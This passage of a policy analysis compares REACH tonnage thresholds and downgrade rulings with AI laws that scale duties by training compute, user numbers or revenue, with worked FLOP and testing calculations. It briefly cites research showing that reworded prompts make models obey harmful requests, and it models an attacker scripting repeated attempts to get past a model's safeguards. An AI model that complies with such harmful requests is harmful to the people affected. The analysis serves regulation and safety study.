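The first ruling concerned a zinc compound that two BASF companies, its only registrants, had each registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes (joined cases A-006-2020 and A-007-2020). After a compliance check, ECHA sent them a draft decision on 27 June 2019 requesting Annex IX data, including a study of genetic damage in live animals and long-term tests on fish. Twelve days later both companies changed their registrations to 10 to 100 tonnes, where Annex IX does not apply. They explained that they had based the higher band on an optimistic forecast,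 that production was "far below 1000 t/y", and that they planned to stop making the substance in 2020. They did not explain whether production was below 100 tonnes, the threshold that mattered.

ECHA refused to consider the change, arguing that REACH did not allow it to and that companies could otherwise escape their responsibilities by downgrading. In its *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), the Board rejected both arguments and annulled the demand for Annex IX data. It found nothing in REACH to stop ECHA from taking a downgrade into account. It reasoned that a compliance check is meant to find gaps in the dossier as it stands when ECHA adopts its decision, and that past breaches are a separate matter. ECHA could disregard a downgrade that was an abuse of procedure, meaning one made without "objective industrial or commercial considerations", but it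 had to examine each case and could not presume bad faith. Two animal-protection groups had intervened in support of the companies because unnecessary studies would have killed animals.

Because REACH counts each legal entity's tonnage separately, the two companies in the case could together have made almost 200 tonnes a year after the downgrade without having to provide any of the Annex IX studies.

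ECHA responded with a test, announced in *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022). A company that moved to a lower tonnage band after a draft decision had to provide evidence of its volume in the preceding calendar year. If that volume was still in the higher band, ECHA ignored the change.

This test failed too, in case A-001-2023. BASF had registered 1,6-dichlorohexane at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and received a draft decision in January 2022. In May it moved down a band, telling ECHA that a single customer, which had always taken more than 100 tonnes a year, had recently announced that it would need less. ECHA checked only the 2021 volume, which was in the higher band. The Board's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) annulled the demand for Annex IX data from BASF, because a single year's volume was not enough evidence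 and ECHA had not examined the company's reasons. The Board added that the burden of proving abuse lay with ECHA. The annulment mattered less for safety this time, because another registrant remained in the higher band and still had to provide the studies.

A similar third dispute involved the next tonnage band up. According to the Board's *Announcement of appeal* (2024), LANXESS moved 1,2-dichlorobenzene out of the top band about five weeks after receiving a draft decision, but ECHA still demanded the Annex X study of rats and their offspring. In Cefic's account of the ruling (A-001-2024), the Board held that people's past exposure to larger volumes did not justify demanding the studies required at those volumes.

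The Board did not find in either BASF case that the company had gamed the threshold. The customer's falling demand is an ordinary reason to cut production, but an evasive company could give the same one. ECHA argued in the second case that many of the reasons companies give for a downgrade can count as industrial or commercial. The agency now asks for volumes from both the previous and the current year and weighs them with other factors, according to its online answer *Will ECHA take into account the dossier update*. This is probably fairer than the old test, but it takes more work and is harder to predict.

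Soon after the first ruling, the law firm Steptoe, in *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*, told companies that they could consider responding to a draft decision by lowering their tonnage band, provided they documented the commercial grounds. Cefic's guide suggests that companies check whether ECHA is evaluating their substance and treat an evaluation as a sign to lower their band if the past year's volume was below it. Both suggestions are lawful, and the second should make registrations more accurate. But a company that follows them can register high to leave room for growth and correct the figure only after ECHA starts evaluating the substance.

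A company that downgrades owes the missing studies as soon as it crosses the threshold again, so the tactic is useful mainly to companies close to a threshold. If they keep their volumes down, exposure falls as well. A company can also stop production after a draft decision, but it then loses its registration. Neither move removes the duty to supply the data once ECHA has adopted the final decision. Cefic cites a case in which a company had to supply the data even though it had stopped making the substance.

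An AI law could close most of this gap by setting in advance the date on which scale is measured, or by using the highest level a developer had reached over the previous few years. Either rule would sometimes require evidence from a developer whose deployment had genuinely shrunk. Under REACH, the strongest objection to such a rule is that animals would die in unneeded tests, but an unneeded AI evaluation mostly wastes money, computing time and skilled staff time.

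## Training compute as the measure of scale

AI laws in the EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models they cover. Compute is AI regulation's closest equivalent to tonnage in the EU's chemical registration law. But unlike tonnage, which measures how much of a chemical a company produces, training compute measures what goes into making a model, so it is the same however many people use the model.

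### How to estimate it

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations.

Take two invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

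- With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- With 400 billion parameters, it is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only those. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the smaller model's.

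The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow this kind of estimate and another based on hardware. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. The 400-billion-parameter model would take about 65 days to train on 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed. An inspector could check one estimate against the other, much as REACH inspectors can compare declared tonnage with invoices.

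### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Threshold | Law | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure |
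| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety documents and incident reports, with the fullest duties only for developers above a revenue line |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

The two EU thresholds have different legal standing. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind developers. Training compute above this level indicates that a model is "general-purpose" if the model can also generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign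 code of practice* reports that the eight models used as reference points ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below the threshold.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot escape the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

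The 70-billion-parameter model is therefore in the EU's lower tier, at 63 times that tier's threshold. Its developer must document the model but does not have to evaluate its safety. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model must evaluate it for systemic risks and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which usually means before training starts. Neither model reaches the American threshold, which would require about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data.

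These AI rules have fewer tiers than REACH, which has four tonnage bands. The EU has two tiers, with thresholds a hundredfold apart, and each American law has a single compute threshold. REACH's top band also has no upper limit, but a company that reaches it has already had to provide three sets of named studies. Under the EU's AI rules, a developer goes from documentation to a general duty to evaluate in one step, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is in the same tier as one trained with 10^27.

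### Changing someone else's model

The guidelines also set a numerical threshold for how much a business must modify a model before it takes on a provider's duties, a question Teichmann found open in the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which by the formula means training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. A business that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own data uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 15,000 of the original. The Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, since it wants to avoid burdening every company that adapts a model. But the rule measures the compute a change uses rather than its effect, so someone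 can strip out a model's safeguards, or train it on a narrow body of dangerous material, and stay far below the threshold. Under REACH, by contrast, a company that turns one substance into another by a chemical reaction has made a new substance and may have to register it, however cheap the reaction was.

If the business does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Oddly, this means that a developer's secrecy can lower the threshold for its customers. A business modifying the 400-billion-parameter model would become a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer had published its compute, but at 3.3 × 10^24, little more than a quarter as much, if it had not.

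### The case for compute

Compute is appealing as a measure largely because it can be estimated early. Developers have to reserve chips and money long before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before anyone has test results. Like tonnage, compute therefore avoids the circular problem in the original US chemical law, under which the regulator needed evidence of risk before it could require testing. Knowing the figure early also gives the regulator and the developer several months to agree on evaluations before the model exists.

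Compute is also reasonably easy to count. The European Commission points out that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure, so the law does not need a separate threshold for each. The Commission considered listing capabilities instead, but decided that general-purpose models vary too much for a precise list to be feasible.

The correlation with capability has a mathematical basis. Researchers have found that each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's prediction error by a roughly constant proportion. They cannot use this to predict which skills a model will have, but models trained with more compute have generally had more skills. Compute also separates developers by their financial resources. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the larger example model would cost about $50 million to train and the smaller one about $9 million, so a high threshold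 exempts most universities and start-ups.

Training compute has another advantage over the production volumes used in REACH, because a developer cannot reduce it after the model is trained. Chemical companies can reduce their production after ECHA asks for expensive studies, and the agency has lost several cases over how to treat companies that do this. A developer can still plan a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or argue about which computing counts, but it has to do so before it knows what the regulator will ask for.

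Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for compute thresholds, want compute to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They argue against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer should take. REACH uses tonnage for both purposes, since the tonnage band determines whether a company owes data and which studies it has to do. A four-step compute ladder with different evaluations at each step would go beyond what Heim and Koessler support.

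### What the count misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. A main piece of evidence is that small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the EU's thresholds in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. They expect distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models to make compute a poor proxy for risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider its use. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project, but the argument can be judged separately from that support.

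In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of text, which a developer uses to train an 8-billion-parameter student. The student's own training takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold. Writing the text takes far more, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the teacher performs two operations per parameter for every token. The AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the total, so the student's total would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would then be in the lower tier but far below 10^25 FLOP, even if it had acquired many of the capabilities that made its teacher a systemic-risk model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered students of frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million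 in compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers have a pretrained model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, raises a different problem. An operation used for it may add much more or less ability than one used for pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, so two models with the same total can differ widely in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The problem remains even though SB 53 explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts training that enhances a model before deployment.

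Neither law counts the computing done when people use the model. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine training thresholds, because a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand tokens. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it uses about a thousand times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, while its training compute stays at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

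Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and models that write out their reasoning. All three changes came within a few months, so the data do not show how much each contributed. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on work under such tight limits. A regulator could therefore find the same model much improved on one test and ordinary on another.

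### Whether a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

A tonne of solvent is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 2007, but a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year because developers find better algorithms and data. If efficiency doubled annually, a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, which would put it below the EU's threshold for requiring an evaluation.

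Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods improve efficiency only a little at low compute but much more at high compute. In Davidson's illustration, which uses made-up numbers, the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. To the extent that this holds, progress helps models above the threshold more than those below it, and fewer dangerous models fall below it than a simple doubling would imply.

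Training budgets are also growing, so more models exceed the compute thresholds. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold and another 126 that may exceed it. At higher thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

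Some critics think that threshold is now far too low. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American cutoff at the same level. He said it was about a hundred times below the leading models, which are at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and warned that it would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Raising the threshold would answer this complaint but worsen the other problem, since it would leave out even more of the efficient small models. Which problem is worse depends on whether the law is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability or only the few most advanced models of the day.

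The AI Act leans towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this level is not fixed. The definition therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could plausibly argue that its model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission has said it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission could manage such arguments case by case for a dozen models, but much less easily for a hundred.

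A threshold set relative to the largest training run would fit the definition better. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine. But developers planning a run would not know exactly where the threshold would be. A model that could help someone build a weapon would also fall below the threshold once competitors had trained large enough models, even though it would be no safer than before.

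The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. This looks similar to the stalled review of REACH's lowest tonnage band. Under SB 53, a state agency is to recommend updates every year from 2027, but legislators do not have to adopt them.

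### The November 2026 loss data

New data from OpenAI suggest that fixed thresholds may be losing their meaning faster than before, though the evidence is harder to interpret than it first appears. On 22 November 2026 the company published a record of its models' log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after the first three, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and 50% gives 0.69, so lower is better.

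METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed pretraining loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year. Under standard scaling laws, the fall in loss should have slowed, because each further reduction takes a larger increase in compute than the last.

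A compute threshold still works if OpenAI simply used far more compute, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is then about as capable as before. If the company found much better methods, the same 10^25 FLOP now produces a stronger model. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not compute, so it does not show which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP.

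People who have studied the chart disagree about how to explain the break in its curve. A METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once, which would make the break partly a one-off catch-up. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's sample is small. METR has since observed that two broader capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår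 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

One company's loss on its own code is weak evidence for rewriting a law, but it does show that regulators should collect loss figures. The Commission already receives compute estimates from developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If these developers also had to report their models' loss on a shared set of text, officials could see each year how well models trained with a given amount of compute predict text, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

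The law could instead measure scale by loss itself, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Its great advantage is that it automatically reflects better algorithms. But it shares one of compute's weaknesses and adds others. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who otherwise welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare.

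Loss is also easier to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would appear useless. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler versions. They are analysing a cap on how capable new models may become, which gives developers a very strong incentive to cheat. Developers would still have some incentive, though a weaker one, if a low loss only required them to run more evaluations.

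### Potential hazard, not exposure

Training compute has strengths as a trigger for requiring evidence, but it is a rough guide to potential hazard, whereas tonnage in REACH is a rough guide to exposure.

When the paint additive in the earlier example went from 8 to 1,500 tonnes a year, its maker owed new studies at each threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model grows from a thousand users in its first year to 200 million in its third, its training compute stays the same, so its developer never reaches another tier. The 70-billion-parameter model could become the more widely used of the two, and its developer would still owe only documentation unless the Commission chose to designate the model on other grounds.

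For some dangers, a compute threshold improves on REACH because it requires the main evidence at the start, whereas the additive damaged livers for years before its tonnage triggered a duty to investigate. Early evidence is better when a few users could do great harm, for example with a model that helps design a pathogen. A compute threshold works less well for harms that build up across a large population, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot, because a widely used modest model may do more harm than a powerful one with few users.

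In chemical law, the closest counterpart to training compute is probably the computer prediction that ECHA uses to flag low-volume substances for fuller testing. Both give a fallible reason to suspect a hazard before anyone has tested for it.

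## User numbers and revenue as the measure of scale

User numbers are the closest thing AI has to tonnage. Unlike training compute, they rise as a model spreads, and so does the number of people a fault can affect. Three laws that apply to AI developers already use user numbers or, in their place, revenue. Unlike REACH, none of them adds named tests at each step.

| Law | Threshold | Where the figure comes from | Effect of crossing it |
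|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The company publishes it every six months, and the Commission can use other data | Once the Commission designates the service: risk assessments, measures against the risks, independent audits, data access for researchers |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; also the number of registered end-users, with no figure set | The Commission considers it when deciding whether to designate a model | The 10,000 create a presumption of high market impact, one of several grounds for treating a model as a systemic risk |
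| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for developers of models above the compute threshold | The company's accounts | The law's fullest duties, including a published safety framework |

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission can adjust the number to maintain that share, according to Article 33 in Legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. This helps the threshold keep its meaning over time, unlike a fixed FLOP figure. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, explains that legislators thought platforms of this size could create or amplify risks to society as a whole. REACH's drafters similarly inferred exposure from volume.

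On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. It is the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI must comply with the added duties by January 2027. It will have to assess and reduce risks including illegal content and negative effects on minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

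The designation rests on OpenAI's own count of people who use ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a monthly average of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, since the chatbot often answers without searching the web. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled.

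Companies count their own users and have a good deal of discretion in how they do it. An "active recipient" is anyone who sees or requests content on the service, whether or not they register, click or buy. Companies should avoid counting the same person twice and leave out bots where they can. Garot notes that the shortest visit that counts can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

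Zalando, an online fashion shop, tested these rules in court. The law covered only the part of its site where outside sellers offer goods, and Zalando estimated from the value of those sales that this part had about 30 million users. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the Commission was entitled to do so because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the outside sellers' listings. Under this ruling, which Zalando has appealed, doubt about the number of users counts against a company that cannot separate them. In the tonnage disputes under REACH, by contrast, ECHA had to prove that a company's move to a lower band was an abuse.

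The EU still has no binding method for counting users. In cases that Meta and TikTok brought over their supervisory fees, the General Court gave the Commission a year to adopt one, and the Commission appealed. *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had made this work a lower priority. The lack of a method hardly matters for ChatGPT, because its search feature has about four times as many users as the threshold requires. An AI law with several tiers would have more companies near a boundary, so it would need a more exact count.

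### Business users and revenue

The EU AI Act lets the Commission treat a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's reach. Its figure of 10,000 business users is a crude guide to reach, because 10,000 sole traders who each use the model once a week would meet it. A developer with a single business customer would fall far below it, even if that customer had put the model into 100 million phones.

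*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more workable method. Every company that gives many people access to a model, whether or not it built the model, would report each month how many EU users had sent the model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the user counts for each model. The threshold would probably be in the millions of users. Röttger and colleagues prefer user counts to revenue or staff numbers because a small company can serve many people.

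They also argue that wide use brings its own dangers, such as political bias or misinformation that shifts opinion slightly across a whole population. They expect these dangers to be less severe than those of highly capable models, but say they are "almost certainly materialising right now". They found that some duties in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, had little to do with harms of this kind. If user numbers trigger duties, those duties should include tests for the harms that grow with user numbers.

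Revenue is easier to verify than a count of users, because companies already keep accounts. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The act itself, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines affiliates as companies under common control. A group therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its revenue among subsidiaries, as it could by splitting its tonnage under REACH.

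Revenue is a poor guide to how many people a model could harm. At $20 a month, about 2.1 million subscribers would bring in $500 million a year, while a free chatbot with 50 million users might earn almost nothing. A large supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would exceed the $500 million threshold through its grocery sales before anyone had used the model. Revenue does indicate which companies can afford to comply, and a law can sensibly take that into account.

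### How many tests a large service needs

For some AI failures, the amount of testing needed can be calculated directly from the amount of use, whereas under REACH nobody calculates the number of test rats from a chemical's tonnage.

Let N be the number of times people use a model in a day and p the probability that any one use ends in a harmful failure. Then:

expected failures per day = N × p

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one answer out of every 100,000. A million uses a day would produce 10 dangerous answers a day, and a billion would produce 10,000, although the model is no worse and each user faces the same risk.

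Before release, nobody knows p, so the developer has to estimate it from tests. If it runs n independent tests, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. To keep expected failures under a limit of k a day, p must be below k/N, so the developer needs about 3N/k clean tests. With a limit of 100 failures a day:

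| Uses per day | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If the law limits the total number of failures, a service with a thousand times as much use needs a thousand times as many tests. This is the best argument for making the evidence duty rise with deployment. If the law limited the failure rate per use instead, the same 30,000 tests would be enough for both services. An individual might reasonably care only about the rate, but a health ministry has reason to care about the total because it has to deal with every poisoning. REACH leans towards the total, since a company's data requirements rise with its output even if each painter's exposure stays the same. The burden on large developers is also proportionate, because the number of tests is always 3% of a single day's uses.

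The limit of 100 is arbitrary, and choosing a real one would be a political decision. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. They propose that a public authority set the permitted failure rate and the conditions of use. Statistical tests would then establish whether a system stays within that rate.

Thirty million tests would be hard to carry out, mainly because somebody has to judge the answers. At two minutes per answer, judging them would take a million hours, or about 550 people working for a year. Software could do the grading, but if it missed half the failures, the developer would need 60 million clean tests to support the same claim. Requiring zero failures would also often reject good models. A model with half the permitted failure rate would still fail at least once in 30 million tests about 78% of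 the time. A fairer rule, set before testing, might allow one failure in about 47 million tests.

Aviation has stricter limits than this. Levy and Perl give the standard for safety-critical functions such as flight control as at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through tests alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Aviation regulators also require a traceable record of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. Developers cannot trace a language model's behaviour to written requirements in the same way, so they depend more on tests.

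### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. No such sample exists before release, so developers write their own prompts or reuse conversations with older models, and people may bring a new model problems they never brought to its predecessor. Even minor changes to a prompt's form can matter. In research cited by Levy and Perl, such changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

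Focusing tests on the questions where dangerous errors occur can also reduce the number needed. If these errors occur only in questions about medicines, and those make up one in a thousand uses, the service with a billion daily uses receives a million such questions a day. A developer could then meet the limit with 30,000 error-free tests on a fair sample of medicine questions, instead of 30 million across all uses. But if the model also gave dangerous advice about electrical repairs, these tests would miss it.

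The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 questions and produces 100 rewordings of each. If the rewordings of a question tend to pass or fail together, the 30,000 tests provide little more information than 300 would. The true failure rate could then be as high as 1%, which at a million uses a day means up to 10,000 daily failures instead of 100.

Some harms show up only across many answers. If a model leans slightly towards one political party, each answer may be defensible, and a pass-or-fail test of individual answers would miss the slant. Testers would have to measure the average slant over many answers, and the regulator would have to decide how much is tolerable in a model that millions of people consult.

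The calculation is least useful for rare disasters. It treats every failure as equally bad, but one answer that helps somebody release a pathogen could do more damage than a million wrong recipes. It also assumes that people encounter failures by chance, whereas an attacker looks for them. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts, just within the limit for a service with a million daily uses. An attacker who uses a script to make 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method because it measures ordinary reliability.

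A thief who copies a model's weights can try to misuse the model any number of times without being counted as a user, and a model that a company uses only internally may have a few hundred users. A low user count therefore should not excuse a developer from testing for catastrophic abilities. User numbers are a better basis for deciding how thoroughly a developer should look for common failures, such as bad medical advice, than for deciding whether it should look for rare and extreme ones.

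### Evidence from monitoring after release

Thirty million tests is a lot to run before release, but a service with a billion uses a day handles that many requests in about 43 minutes. Suppose its true failure rate is one in a million, ten times the limit. A developer that ran 30,000 tests before release would have had a 97% chance of seeing no failures. On the first day of full use, about 1,000 people would encounter one. If the developer noticed, it would learn within a day about the problem its tests had missed because there were too few of them, but those people would already have experienced the failures.

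A staged release would expose fewer of them:

1. The developer runs 30,000 clean tests, which support up to a million uses a day.
2. It holds the service at that level for 30 days, collecting 30 million uses, and stops if failures exceed the limit.
3. If monitoring finds no failures in those 30 days, the record supports a billion uses a day under the same limit of 100 failures.

Each stage provides the evidence for the next, which rarely happens with chemicals. The paint additive maker in the earlier example learned nothing about liver damage from its sales, because nobody was recording the painters' health. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log each request and answer, as far as privacy law and its customer contracts allow.

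Developers still have to find the failures in their logs. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that when bad outcomes are rare, human overseers will struggle to find them even in a representative sample. If one answer in 10 million is dangerous and staff read 10,000 random answers a day, they will find one about every 1,000 days. Developers therefore also need user complaints and software that flags suspicious conversations. If these methods catch only one failure in ten, the month of monitoring needed at a million uses a day becomes ten months. They may never catch a failure that leaves no trace in the conversation, such as when a user takes the wrong dose and doesn't come back.

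Outsiders can find some of what a developer misses or would prefer not to report. Under the DSA, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks of its service. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents. An incident count is hard to interpret on its own, because fifty incidents would be alarming in a million uses but might be an excellent record in 100 billion. Regulators would learn much more if developers also had to report the number of uses and describe how they had looked for failures.

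### Copies and customers that nobody counts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer usually cannot tell how many people are using it. One downloaded copy may sit unused while another serves a million customers, and the owner of either can pass on more copies. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, "likes" and similar public figures as measures of reach. REACH does not have this problem, because a customer who buys a tonne of solvent cannot turn it into a thousand tonnes.

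Their proposal partly avoids the difficulty by requiring reports from the companies that host a model, not just its developer. They leave out people who run a model on their own computers because they expect them to be too few to affect a threshold in the millions. That is reasonable for harms such as bias, which depend on mass use, but it does not help with an attacker who needs only one private copy.

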